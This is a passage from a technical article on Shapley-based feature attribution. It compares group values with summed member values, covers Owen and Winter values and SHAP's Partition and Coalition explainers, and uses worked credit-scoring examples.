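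In larger trees the result is usually a mixture. Frye and colleagues found that TreeSHAP stayed close to marginal replacement in their drug-use example but gave extra credit to the most predictive feature, because trees tend to split on that feature first. Aas and colleagues warn that TreeSHAP can be highly inaccurate when features are dependent.

Lundberg's team later added marginal replacement to TreeSHAP, and *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) describes that as the version TreeSHAP implements. However, SHAP's TreeExplainer still uses the path-dependent rule unless the user supplies background data, so omitting this optional argument changes the definition of an absent feature.

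### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Researchers still disagree about the default. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard and doesn't consider the marginal one. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction*, also define SHAP through conditional expectations. Patel uses the default settings of the SHAP and LIME libraries, which are marginal, and treats this as a limit on the study's conclusions. So the SHAP value that software usually prints is a different quantity from the SHAP value as usually defined. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report which value function they used, since every attribution method makes such assumptions.

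A test outside the Shapley literature also suggests that there is no single correct attribution. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast a simple chaotic system and derived reference explanations from the system's known equations. They needed different references for different families of methods, because the families measure different things.

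The choice between marginal and conditional replacement matters less when strongly dependent features are treated as one. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that both methods give the same credit to groups that are independent of one another. In the example with four kinds of borrower, treating the two past-due measures as a single feature gives that feature a credit of 1/2 and the protective factor 0 under either method.

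## Credit for a group and the sum of its members' credits

In the example with four kinds of borrower, the two past-due measures received a credit of 1/2 when treated as a single feature. Their separate attributions under marginal replacement add up to 7/24 + 7/24 = 7/12. Both calculations use the same model, borrower and background data.

The *summed value* of a group is the sum of its members' attributions. The *group value* is the credit the group receives when the tool treats it as one feature from the start, so its members are always present or absent together. The theorem behind SHAP allows either. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) points out that a single feature can be as large as a whole image.

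The group value of G comes from the Shapley formula with groups as the players. It is a weighted average of the differences v(T ∪ G) − v(T), where T runs over every collection of the other groups. In the credit model with the all-zero baseline, let the past-due measures form the group {1, 2} and leave the protective factor on its own. The group value is

1/2 × [ v({1, 2}) − v(none) ] + 1/2 × [ v({1, 2, 3}) − v({3}) ] = 1/2 × (1 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 0) = 1.

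When the past-due measures are credited as a group, they get 1 and the protective factor gets 0. When they are credited separately, their credits sum to 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3, which leaves −1/3 for the protective factor. Both divisions add up to 1, so completeness can't be used to tell which is right.

The group's credit differs from the sum of its members' credits because it is calculated from only four of the eight masks. Those four always keep or mask the two past-due measures together, so the calculation leaves out inputs such as (2, 0, 2), where the protective factor has its effect.

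The group value measures how much the output depends on the past-due record as a whole, which is what a loan officer needs to know when asking how much a borrower's payment history mattered. The summed value is the total credit the two columns receive when either can be present without the other. An analyst who has already published a chart of attributions by column needs the summed value for a subtotal that matches the chart.

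The group value is also less detailed. *Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to ways of dividing credit, gives the example of a fraud detector. Merging several fraud signals into one player preserves their joint contribution but hides which signal mattered, unless a further step divides the credit within the group, as Owen values do.

### Where the gap comes from

We can find the exact source of the gap by splitting the output into dividends. The *dividend* of a set of features T, written d(T), is the part of the output due to those features jointly and to none of T's smaller subsets. Game theorists call it the Harsanyi dividend. For a single feature, it is the change from adding that feature alone, so d({1}) = v({1}) − v(none). For a larger set, it is v(T) − v(none) minus the dividends of all the smaller sets inside T.

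In the credit model, each past-due measure has a dividend of 1, because either one alone makes default almost certain. Together they also produce an output of 1, but their individual dividends add up to 2, so the pair has a dividend of −1 to remove the double counting.

A Shapley value divides each dividend equally among the features in T. A group's summed value therefore includes the fraction

(number of T's features that are in G) / (number of features in T).

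When groups are the players, each dividend is divided equally among the groups that T touches. The group value includes the fraction

1 / (number of groups that T touches),

provided that G is one of them. The table applies both rules to the group {1, 2}.

| Set T | Dividend | Fraction in the summed value | Fraction in the group value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2} | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
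| {1, 2} | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 3} | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {2, 3} | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| **Dividends times fractions, added up** | | **4/3** | **1** |

Only the last set separates the two numbers. The difference is 2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/3.

For a fixed value function, effects of one or two features contribute equally to the group value and to the sum of the members' credits. If both features of a pair are in G, the group gets the whole dividend either way, and if only one is, it gets half. Effects of three or more features can make the two totals differ, but only when the features are spread unevenly over the groups. Three features in three different groups give each group 1/3 of the dividend under both rules, and four features split two and two give each group 1/2. If two features are in one group and a third is in another, the group with two gets 2/3 when its members'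 credits are summed, but its group value is 1/2.

We can therefore tell in advance when the choice matters. With a fixed baseline or marginal replacement, a model has no dividends for sets of three or more features if it is a sum of terms that each use at most two features. The summed value and the group value therefore always agree for an ensemble of decision trees that are two splits deep. They can differ for deeper trees and most neural networks. The credit model has a three-feature effect only because of the sigmoid, so explaining the logit instead gives the past-due measures 40 under both rules.

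### More debt, less credit for debt

Chen and colleagues use the credit model to argue that summing can give perverse answers. They raise x₁, the number of late payments, from 2 to 4 and leave the rest of the borrower's file unchanged.

| Credit for the past-due measures | Input (2, 2, 2) | Input (4, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Summed Shapley values | 4/3 | 7/6 |
| Group value | 1 | 1 |
| Summed Integrated Gradients | 2 | 3/2 |

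The borrower now has more late payments and a higher logit, 30 instead of 10, yet the summed Shapley value falls from 1.33 to about 1.17. Of the eight outputs in the coalition table, only v({1, 3}) changes noticeably, from 0 to 1, because four late payments outweigh the protective factor even with nothing owed. This adds 1/6 to the attribution of x₁ but takes 1/3 from that of x₂, a net loss of 1/6. x₂ loses credit because default is already certain when it is added to x₁ and x₃.

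The group value can't fall in this way. It consists of differences v(T ∪ G) − v(T), and x₁ takes its actual value only in the first term. If more late payments never lower the predicted risk, raising x₁ can't lower that term. In this example the rise is too small to see because the predicted probability was already 0.99995.

Chen and colleagues call the fall in the summed values "absurd". The arithmetic is consistent. The protective factor now offsets less, so its attribution shrinks from −1/3 to −1/6, and the values for the past-due measures have a smaller negative value to balance. But a lender who reported the summed value as the effect of past-due debt would tell the borrower that the debt counted for less after it got worse.

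The second example changes the model to sigmoid(−10 + 5x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), where x₁ now counts payments less than three months late and x₂ counts payments more than three months late. A borrower starts with three of each. The three shorter delays then pass the three-month mark, which changes the input from (3, 3, 2) to (0, 6, 2) but leaves the total at six late payments. The summed Shapley value drops from 1.25 to 1.00 and the summed Integrated Gradients from 1.80 to 1.50, while the group value stays at 1.00.

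Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a model trained on a public credit-scoring dataset with ten features. They took a borrower with several late payments and moved one of them from the 30-to-59-day band to the 60-to-89-day band. The summed credit for past-due information fell with both Shapley values and Integrated Gradients, but not with a method that assigns credit to groups first. The example is a single borrower chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

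### Integrated Gradients has only one group number

Integrated Gradients gives a group the same value whether it treats the group as one feature or sums the members' attributions. Suppose a single variable moves all the members of a group linearly from their baseline values to their actual values. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to this variable is the sum of the members' gradients, each multiplied by the difference between that member's actual and baseline values. Increasing every group's variable at the same rate follows the same straight-line path that the method uses for individual features, so integrating the derivative along it gives the sum of the members' attributions.

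The credits of the past-due measures sum to 2.00 because credit on the straight path is proportional to the change in the logit. The sum isn't a side effect of adding up columns, so regrouping can't bring it down to 1.00. For the input (2, 2, 2), the past-due measures contribute 40 to a net logit change of 20, which gives 2. For (4, 2, 2), they contribute 60 to a net change of 40, which gives 3/2. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same sums here. Its RevealCancel rule gives 1 for both inputs, because the positive contributions it bundles together happen to be exactly those of the past-due group.

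Chen and colleagues recommend Shapley values over groups instead. Integrated Gradients has an advantage over summed Shapley values, since its group sums do not change under a linear recoding of the columns inside the group. However, these sums still break the rule that a worse payment record should not reduce the credit assigned to that record.

### Correlation can open the gap by itself

The dividends are computed from the value function, which depends on more than the model. For example, under conditional replacement, correlated features can create a three-feature dividend even when the model uses only one feature.

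In this example, the model is f = x₁, and x₂ and x₃ are exact copies of x₁. All three are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the explained input is (1, 1, 1). The conditional value function is 0 for the empty set and 1 for every other set, because any one feature determines the others. The three features are interchangeable, so each gets 1/3, and the credits of x₂ and x₃ sum to 2/3. If x₂ and x₃ are treated as a single player, there are two interchangeable players, and the group gets 1/2. The gap of 1/6 comes from the dividend of {1, 2, 3}, which is 1. With marginal replacement, both methods give {2, 3} a credit of 0, because the model doesn't use either copy.

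This grouping is poor because it separates features that carry the same information. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that a group's credit can differ from the sum of its members' credits even when the groups are independent of each other. Their model is f = x₂x₃, with the groups {1, 2} and {3}. All the features average zero, and x₁ is related to x₂ but not to x₃. Suppose x₁ is an exact copy of x₂. As before, every feature is −1 or 1, and the explained input is (1, 1, 1).

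| Credit | {1, 2} | {3} |
|---|---|---|
| Group value, marginal or conditional | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Summed value, marginal | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Summed value, conditional | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Without x₁ in the data, x₂ and x₃ would get 1/2 each. Adding a copy that the model doesn't use lowers the summed credit of the group it joins. With the copy, x₃ contributes in more orders of arrival, because it can complete the product after either x₁ or x₂.

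The table also shows that when the groups are independent of each other, marginal and conditional replacement give the same group value, but the sums of the members' attributions can still differ. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that these sums also agree if the model adds up separate effects of the groups. Otherwise, an analyst who groups correlated columns to avoid choosing between marginal and conditional replacement still has to choose if they sum the columns' attributions.

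### What the groupShapley study found

Jullum and colleagues, whose groupShapley method computes group values with conditional replacement, proved that the group value equals the summed value under two conditions:

- **No interaction across groups:** the model is a sum of functions, each of which uses the features of one group only.
- **Independent groups:** the features in one group carry no information about the features in any other.

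This is because, when both conditions hold, no set of features that spans two groups has a joint effect, so every nonzero dividend belongs to a single group. The group's credit is then its own function's output minus that function's average. With marginal replacement or a fixed baseline, the first condition is enough, because these value functions don't use one group's values to fill in another's.

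Jullum and colleagues acknowledge that practical problems rarely meet both conditions. To see what happens when the conditions fail, they simulated ten normally distributed features with correlations of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They divided the features into three groups (of four, four and two) or into five pairs. One set of models was linear and the other added up cosines of the features. Each set had a version without interactions, one with interactions inside groups and one with interactions across groups. The interaction terms were products such as x₁x₅ in the linear models, and ab + ab² + a²b for each interacting pair a and b in the cosine models.

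They rescaled every model's output to a standard deviation of 1, then measured the average absolute difference between the summed value and the group value over 100 test points. They knew the true distribution of the features, so no error came from estimating it, but they approximated each conditional average with 1,000 random draws.

| Model | Gap at zero correlation | Gap as correlation rises |
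|---|---|---|
| Linear, all three versions | Close to zero | Grows |
| Cosines, without interactions or with interactions inside groups | Close to zero | Grows |
| Cosines, with interactions across groups | Large | No clear further growth |

A further experiment fixed the correlation inside groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The gap stayed small while the groups were weakly correlated. With five pairs, it grew only when the correlation between groups was strong, but with three larger groups, it grew with any increase. So in these models, dependence between groups widened the gap, while strong dependence inside them had little effect.

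Most of these results follow from the dividends. When features are independent, a linear model with products of two features has no dividends for sets of three or more features, so adding interactions across groups should leave the gap at zero, as it did. Correlation creates such dividends under conditional replacement, and the gap grew.

In the last row of the table, the simulation shows a large gap where the exact gap must be zero. Every term in that cosine model uses at most two features, and at zero correlation, conditional replacement is the same as marginal replacement, so all dividends beyond pairs are zero. Sampling error may have caused the simulated gap. Jullum and colleagues say that their random draws keep the measured gap from being exactly zero even where it should be zero in theory, and terms such as ab² vary widely from draw to draw. This is an inference and may not be the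 full explanation, because the cosine model with the same terms inside groups had no such gap. Either way, the result is not good evidence that pairwise interactions across groups make the two values differ.

### Categories that become several columns

Many analysts add up attributions without thinking of it as a choice about how to credit a group. Most models need numbers, so one-hot encoding turns a category such as housing status into yes-or-no columns, one for each possible answer, with exactly one "yes" per person. SHAP then produces separate attributions for "rents", "owns" and "other", but the user wants one for housing.

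The function *collapse_shap* in the R package shapviz adds up the SHAP values of a group's members. Its documentation gives one-hot columns as the typical application. The function receives only a table of finished SHAP values, so it can't compute a value for the group as a single unit, which would require running the model again.

The Python library Alibi can either treat the encoded columns of a categorical feature as one group or sum their separate SHAP values. The GitHub issue *KernelShap redundant/incorrect API for OHE of the categorical features* argues for removing the option to sum. Grouping the columns gives the same SHAP values as putting the encoding step inside the model and explaining the original category, whereas the sums do not converge to those values. The issue suggests that summing was a rule of thumb carried over from TreeSHAP.

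A small example shows what goes wrong. An applicant rents and has a short credit history. The baseline is someone who owns a home and has a long history. Two decision trees both return 1 for high risk and 0 otherwise:

- Tree A returns 1 if the history is short and "rents" is yes.
- Tree B returns 1 if the history is short, "owns" is no and "rents" is yes.

The trees give the same output for every real applicant, because none has "yes" for both renting and owning. The trees' Shapley values are as follows.

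| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| "Rents" column | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| "Owns" column | 0 | 1/3 |
| **Housing, summed value** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **Housing, group value** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Summing gives housing more credit in tree B only because of inputs that describe a person who both rents and owns, or does neither. Calculating the group value never creates such inputs, because it always replaces the housing columns together. Summing also distorts the result for credit history, whose credit drops from 1/2 to 1/3 even though it has nothing to do with the encoding.

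Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove the corresponding result for conditional replacement. The group value of the encoded columns equals the Shapley value of the original categorical feature, and the other features keep their pre-encoding Shapley values. They call summing the columns' separate Shapley values "generally not justified and false".

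Their simulation used a category with three levels and three continuous features whose coefficients depended on the category. The category's summed attribution often had the wrong sign. It also changed with the encoding, and dropping one of the redundant columns, a common variant, made the errors much larger in this example.

Summing did less damage on real data. Amoukou and colleagues trained a random forest on census records using only marital status, type of employer, race and education. Switching from summed values to group values changed the ranking of the four variables in 10% of 5,000 cases. Education looked important overall with summed values but unimportant with group values. They caution that the share of changed rankings could be higher or lower in other data.

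Seldon, the company behind Alibi, gives a worked example using census data with 12 features and a logistic regression. The ranking is the same whether the user groups the encoded columns or explains the original categories. The example doesn't test summing the columns' credits, but that would have given the same ranking too, because the example explains the log-odds, for which logistic regression has no interactions. Testing whether the options are interchangeable would require a model with interactions.

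### The case for summing

Summing remains common partly because, once the individual attributions exist, users can add them up without running the model again, even if the groups change later. Miroshnikov and colleagues list two drawbacks of group values. They have to be recomputed whenever the groups change, and they don't help with finding the attributions of single features.

This argument is strongest for tree models. According to Amoukou and colleagues, summing was the only way TreeSHAP could handle categories at the time. Their method can treat columns as a group, but it took about a minute to explain 1,000 predictions on census data, while TreeSHAP took about three seconds. Some of the extra time goes into estimating conditional distributions more accurately.

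Tree models do not inherently have this limitation. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) gives a proof for the version of TreeSHAP that uses marginal replacement, and notes that the proof adapts easily to one-hot columns. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls summing the credits of such columns "a common misconception" and recommends Owen values, which add up to the group value.

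Grouping features reduces computation for methods that work with any model. The number of masks doubles with each additional feature or group that is masked separately, so putting 50 features into five groups reduces the number of masks by a factor of more than 10 trillion. *shapr* (2025) describes an R package that computes group values when the user supplies a list of groups, and gives the reduced computation as one reason to use them.

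In some applications, it isn't feasible to compute every member's credit and add them up. In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas explained a model that detects inflammatory bowel disease from gene activity. They arranged 4,834 genes into 23 sets with known biological roles. Even with only 23 sets, they had to sample 5,000 combinations of sets instead of evaluating all of them.

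Jullum and colleagues conclude in their technical report that there is no reason to prefer the summed value, because it is slower to compute and is not, in general, a Shapley value for the groups. A principled argument for the summed value comes from a different field. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) study how to pay the owners of training data, where the players are data points and v(S) is the performance of a model trained on the points in S. They show that, under a common condition, an owner can increase their expected total payment by splitting one dataset between two companies, which they call a shell company attack.

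The condition is that U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) is positive, where U(s) is the average performance with s data points. When s = 0 and performance depends only on the number of points, this expression is the dividend of a three-member set. In the credit model, the three-feature dividend is positive, and splitting the past-due record into two players likewise raises the record's total credit from 1 to 4/3.

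Lee and colleagues therefore add to group versions of the usual Shapley axioms the requirement that a group's credit must not depend on how the other features are grouped. They prove that the summed value is the only rule that meets all these requirements. The group value fails the added requirement. For example, the protective factor's credit is −1/3 when the past-due measures are separate and 0 when they form a group, although the protective factor is on its own in both cases.

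Once the past-due measures form a group, the protective factor doesn't change the output in any combination of groups, yet summing still gives it −1/3. A user has to choose between a rule that ignores how the other features are grouped, as summing does, and a rule that gives zero credit to a group that makes no difference to the output.

The argument for summing is more persuasive for data markets than for features. Summing protects against regrouping only if everyone agrees on the smallest units. A data point is a fairly natural unit, but a column is not, because an engineer can record the same fact in one column or in ten. Each new column adds a player to the game, and the summed values can change even if the model's predictions do not.

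## How the choice of groups changes the credit

Treating the two past-due measures as one feature gives the pair a credit of 1, but it doesn't show how much of that came from the number of late payments and how much from the amount owed. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives both figures by dividing the output among groups and then dividing each group's credit among its members. The user has to choose the groups, and in the credit model that choice alone can change the protective factor's attribution from 0 to −1/2.

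### The Owen value

A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features can arrive. The Owen value uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive one straight after another. For a feature j in a group B, the formula is

Ωⱼ = Σ Σ [ t! (L − t − 1)! / L! ] × [ s! (b − s − 1)! / b! ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {j}) − v(Q ∪ S) ].

L is the number of groups and b is the number of features in B. The outer sum runs over every collection of t groups other than B, and Q contains all the features in those groups. The inner sum runs over every set S of s features in B other than j. Each of the other groups is therefore either entirely present or entirely absent, while j's own group can be partly present.

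Suppose the past-due measures form the group {1, 2} and the protective factor is on its own, with the all-zero baseline as before. For x₁, both fractions are always 1/2, so each change in output has a weight of 1/4:

Ω₁ = 1/4 × [v({1}) − v(none)] + 1/4 × [v({1, 2}) − v({2})] + 1/4 × [v({1, 3}) − v({3})] + 1/4 × [v({1, 2, 3}) − v({2, 3})] = 1/4 × (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) = 1/2.

The amount owed, x₂, also gets 1/2. The protective factor can be added only before both past-due measures or after both, and it changes nothing in either case, so it gets 0. Choosing other groups changes these credits.

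| Groups | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley values) | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| {1, 2} and {3} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| {1, 3} and {2} | 1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| {2, 3} and {1} | 1 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Every row adds up to 1 and describes the same model, borrower and baseline. The protective factor lowers the output only if it arrives between the two past-due measures, which happens in two of the six possible orders. Grouping the past-due measures rules out both of those orders. Grouping the protective factor with x₁ keeps them and rules out two orders in which it has no effect, so its average effect grows from −2/6 to −2/4. The Shapley values are the plain average of the three grouped rows, because each order separates exactly one of the three pairs.

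In the third row, x₁ and x₂ also get different credit, although the model handles them identically and the borrower has the same value for both. *Dimensions of Power* lists symmetry as the one classical Shapley property that the Owen value gives up. Two interchangeable features are guaranteed equal credit only if they are in the same group or each is in a group of its own.

*Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses an equivalent two-step definition of Owen values to explain predictions about networks that change over time, where each event in the network is a group of features. The first step finds what the group value would be if only some of the group's members were available. The second step computes the members' Shapley values, using those group values as the payoffs. For the group {1, 3}, the group value would be 1/2 with only x₁, −1/2 with only x₃, and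 0 with both. The Owen values of x₁ and x₃ are therefore 1/2 and −1/2.

The members' Owen values therefore always add up to the group value. An analyst can chart single columns with group subtotals without the mismatch between summed values and group values that arises with Shapley values.

Owen values also take less computation than Shapley values. With 50 columns in ten groups of five, computing a feature's exact Owen value requires comparing the model's output with and without that feature in 8,192 combinations of the others, against about 563 trillion for its Shapley value. When even 8,192 is too many, random sampling can estimate the Owen value. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that works with any model and proves bounds on its error. Each sample combines some of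 the other groups, some members of the feature's own group and one background row.

### Groups inside groups

Groups can contain smaller groups. A lender might group late payments and the amount owed as "past-due debt", then group that with card balances as "debt". The Winter value, introduced by Eyal Winter in 1989, extends the Owen value to such a hierarchy. It averages each feature's marginal contribution over the orders of arrival that keep every group together at every level.

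To compute it for a feature j, follow the hierarchy from the top down to j. At each split, j's own branch has some sibling branches, and any of them may be present. The formula multiplies one Shapley fraction for each split:

Wⱼ = Σ Π [ sₖ! (nₖ − sₖ − 1)! / nₖ! ] × [ v(P ∪ {j}) − v(P) ].

Split k has nₖ branches, of which sₖ siblings are present, and P contains every feature in the branches present at any level. The product covers the splits above j, and the sum covers every choice of present siblings. One level of groups gives the Owen value, and no groups gives the Shapley value. If every split has two branches, each fraction equals 1/2.

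### How SHAP builds its tree

SHAP's PartitionExplainer uses this kind of two-branch hierarchy. SHAP's documentation calls the results Owen values. *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Fulop, 2024) shows that they are Winter values for a binary tree, and notes that the method is SHAP's default for text and images.

The main attraction of grouping features in a tree is speed. In a balanced binary tree with 1,024 features, each feature has ten splits above it, so there are 1,024 combinations of present siblings per feature, or about a million in total. This total grows with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature. A lopsided tree that splits off one feature at a time loses this advantage.

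Fulop cites a theorem of Winter's that a group's total credit doesn't depend on how the hierarchy divides the group internally, so replacing the whole branch with a single feature would leave its total unchanged. The total does depend on the rest of the tree, so the documentation's claim that a group of correlated features always gets the credit it "would have had if treated as a group" is true only in a limited sense.

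Suppose each feature in the credit model stands for a group of correlated columns. If the three groups are treated equally, the protective group's value is −1/3. PartitionExplainer can't return −1/3 because its binary tree has to join two of the groups first. The three possible trees give the protective group 0, −1/2 and −1/2.

For a fixed value function, the documentation's claim holds for any tree if no dividend, or joint effect, spans three or more groups, because the tree then doesn't affect the group totals. Every tree splits a joint effect between two groups equally. When three groups are involved, a binary tree gives half to the group that splits off first and a quarter to each of the others, instead of a third to each. Linear models with a fixed baseline or marginal replacement have no joint effects across three or more groups, and according to the documentation, PartitionExplainer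 returns ordinary Shapley values for linear models.

The documentation also describes correlations as "accounted for", since a group's total doesn't depend on inputs that keep some of its members and replace others. But PartitionExplainer still uses such inputs to divide the total among the members. For example, (2, 0, 2) keeps one past-due measure and replaces the other.

In practice the results often resemble Shapley values. SHAP's *Exact explainer*, a worked example that predicts income from census data, describes the differences for tabular data as generally "not large". SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0*, which explains house-price predictions made from eight features, says the results are similar because the calculation measures each feature's effect both with all other features masked and with none masked, and these two effects bound the attribution. The credit model is a counterexample,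 because the protective factor's effect is 0 in both situations but its Shapley value is −1/3. Close agreement on a few datasets is therefore weak evidence that the results will agree for models with strong three-way effects.

When PartitionExplainer reaches its limit on model evaluations, it stops partway down the tree and divides a branch's credit equally among the features in it. For an image, this slightly blurs the map of credit. In a table, a column the model doesn't use can get the same credit as its neighbour. SHAP's *Partition explainer* gives this as the reason the method isn't the default for tabular data.

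Until 2025, users could not place three or more groups side by side in PartitionExplainer. SHAP's *Release notes* (2026) record that version 0.48.0, of 12 June 2025, added CoalitionExplainer, which Fulop wrote. It accepts any hierarchy written as a nested list of names. In the housing example, "area" contains "location" (latitude and longitude) and "neighbours" (income and population). The computation at each split doubles with every additional branch. With no groups, CoalitionExplainer reproduced the exact Shapley values, and with PartitionExplainer's own tree it reproduced PartitionExplainer's results. Version 0.49.0, of October 2025, fixed an error in how CoalitionExplainer built the tree.

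The code in the housing example passes its two custom hierarchies to PartitionExplainer as nested lists of names. The documentation describes a hierarchy argument for PartitionExplainer, but that argument takes a clustering matrix and is missing from the method's call signature. Anyone who copies those lines may get attributions for an automatic tree instead of their own, so CoalitionExplainer is safer.

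### Grouping by meaning, correlation or interaction

*Dimensions of Power* recommends grouping features by meaning, so that features people would naturally interpret or remove together belong to the same group. In its example of a fraud detector, a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN form a group because they all describe the circumstances of a login. Such groups are easy to explain to a customer, and an analyst can define them before seeing any results. However, features with related meanings may be statistically unrelated, and groups with different meanings may be strongly dependent.

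Grouping features by correlation requires no knowledge of the subject, but it requires a measure of how close two columns are. PartitionExplainer's default tree for tables uses SciPy's correlation distance, which is one minus the correlation. This puts two columns with a correlation of −1 as far apart as possible, even though each determines the other. Miroshnikov and colleagues instead use the maximal information coefficient, which also detects negative and curved relationships. SHAP can also cluster features by how much information they share about the outcome. In the census example, only relationship and marital status share more than half of their explanatory power.

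The measure used to group features can change their attributions. Late payments lower a person's credit score, so x₁ and x₃ may have a strong negative correlation. SciPy's distance would put them in separate groups, while the maximal information coefficient could put them in the same group, which would make the protective factor's attribution −1/2 instead of 0.

*Shapley Sets* (Sivill and Flach, 2023) groups features by interaction. Two sets of features interact if their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The algorithm tests sets of features on sampled inputs, splitting a set in half whenever it finds an interaction, until it has located the features responsible. The number of tests grows slightly faster than the number of features. Each final group receives the change in output that it causes on its own, which equals its Shapley value because the groups don't interact.

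For example, if f = x₁ + 2x₂x₃, the input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is all zeros, Shapley values give each feature 1. Shapley Sets gives 1 to x₁ and 2 to the group {x₂, x₃}, because the output would fall by 2 if either x₂ or x₃ went back to zero.

These groups also depend on the value function. With a fixed baseline, they reflect interactions inside the model. Conditional replacement also groups duplicate features together, even if the model uses only one of them. Sivill and Flach present this as a way to use conditional replacement without giving an unused feature separate credit.

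In the credit model, however, the sigmoid makes all three features interact, so the rule puts them in one group with a credit of 1, which explains nothing. Many models that output a probability have the same problem. Explaining the logit instead avoids it if the logit is a sum of separate contributions from each feature. The algorithm ignores interactions below a threshold, so the user can raise the threshold to get smaller groups, but then has to justify the value chosen.

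None of the three approaches finds groups that are correct for every purpose. Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, conclude that the Owen value's effectiveness "critically depends" on how the user defines the groups. They report that their own grouping method gives more precise attributions on images and tabular data.

### Storing the same facts in different columns

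A lender can store the same payment history in several ways, and Chen and colleagues compare two. The first has one column for the number of payments less than three months late and another for the number more than three months late. The second replaces the first of these columns with the total number of late payments. Either pair of columns can be calculated from the other.

Their model for the separate counts is sigmoid(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃), where x₁ counts the shorter delays, x₂ the longer ones, and x₃ is another feature. It becomes sigmoid(−10 + x₁ + x₂ + x₃) when x₁ is the total. The baseline is all zeros, and the borrower's values are (0, 40, 20) in the separate form, which become (40, 40, 20) in the cumulative form. (Chen and colleagues print the second set as (20, 20, 20), a slip that doesn't affect the result.)

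Any single nonzero value here makes default almost certain. In the separate form, two features differ from the baseline and share the credit equally, so payment history gets 1/2. In the cumulative form, three features differ, and payment history gets two of the three equal shares, or 2/3. Both forms contain the same information about the borrower and lead to the same prediction.

In the second example, a model predicts bankruptcy from a company's total assets (x₁), retained earnings (x₂) and sales (x₃), using sigmoid(−10 + 3x₁ + 4x₂ + 5x₃). The input is (5, 5, 5). Analysts often replace retained earnings with their ratio to total assets, which is 1 for this company. The table shows the combined credit for assets and earnings.

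| Change in how the data is stored | Summed Shapley values | Summed Integrated Gradients | Group value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments: separate to cumulative | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.50 |
| Retained earnings: amount to ratio | 0.66 to 0.50 | 0.58 to 0.49 | 0.50 to 0.50 |

The summed Shapley value falls because the recoded model multiplies the ratio by total assets, whose baseline is zero, so the ratio has no effect by itself. Integrated Gradients is unaffected by linear recodings like the first one, but a ratio makes its path curve. As the features rise from zero, the product of assets and ratio grows slowly at first and is still small when the predicted probability jumps from near 0 to near 1.

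The ratio example depends on a convention, since the baseline ratio is 0 divided by 0 and Chen and colleagues set it to 0. The group value doesn't depend on this choice. It uses only inputs in which the group's columns all take their actual values or all take their baseline values, and the model's output for those inputs is the same in either form. Any recoding that loses no information and stays inside the group leaves the group value unchanged, though it can change how Owen values divide that value within the group. Recoding with a ratio of earnings to sales, which belong to different groups here, could change the group values themselves.

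Chen and colleagues suggest that if the same facts could reasonably be recorded in several ways, the columns that hold them should form one group. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes how someone preparing data can change how it is recorded to hide the importance of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, while barely changing the model's predictions.

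Chen and colleagues sorted the ten features in their credit-scoring data into six groups: late payments (three columns), card balances, income (two), loans (two), dependents and age. They explained the prediction for a 30-year-old with nine late payments and card balances 1% over the limit. Among individual columns, card balances had the largest attribution under Shapley values, Integrated Gradients and Owen values. Among groups, late payments ranked first and card balances second under all three methods. The main reason reported for the borrower's risk therefore depends on whether attributions are listed by column or by group.

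Owen values also gave late payments much more credit than the other methods did. All the results use an all-zero baseline, which compares this borrower with someone aged 0 who has no income.

### Why grouping dependent features makes attributions more stable

Marginal attributions are unstable because they use the model's output for inputs that never occur, where two equally accurate models can give different outputs. Replacing whole groups avoids many of these inputs. If the groups are independent, a real person could have any combination of one group's values from the borrower and another's from a background row. Marginal and conditional replacement then give the same average output for every set of whole groups.

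Miroshnikov and colleagues use this to prove that marginal group values are stable when the groups are independent. They also show that the two types of replacement still roughly agree when the groups are weakly dependent.

In the example with four kinds of borrower, where the past-due measures are independent of the protective factor, marginal Shapley values gave the protective factor a misleading −1/12. With the groups {1, 2} and {3}, the Owen values are 1/4, 1/4 and 0 under either type of replacement. The protective factor now gets 0 because the Owen calculation never measures its effect on a borrower with only one kind of past-due debt.

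The split of credit within a group can remain unstable. In the copied-feature example, the models x₁ and 101x₁ − 100x₂ both give the group {1, 2} a credit of 1/2. Owen values with marginal replacement still split that credit into 1/2 and 0 for the first model, and 50.5 and −50 for the second. A bank that retrains its model could report the group's credit with some confidence, but not the credit of either column.

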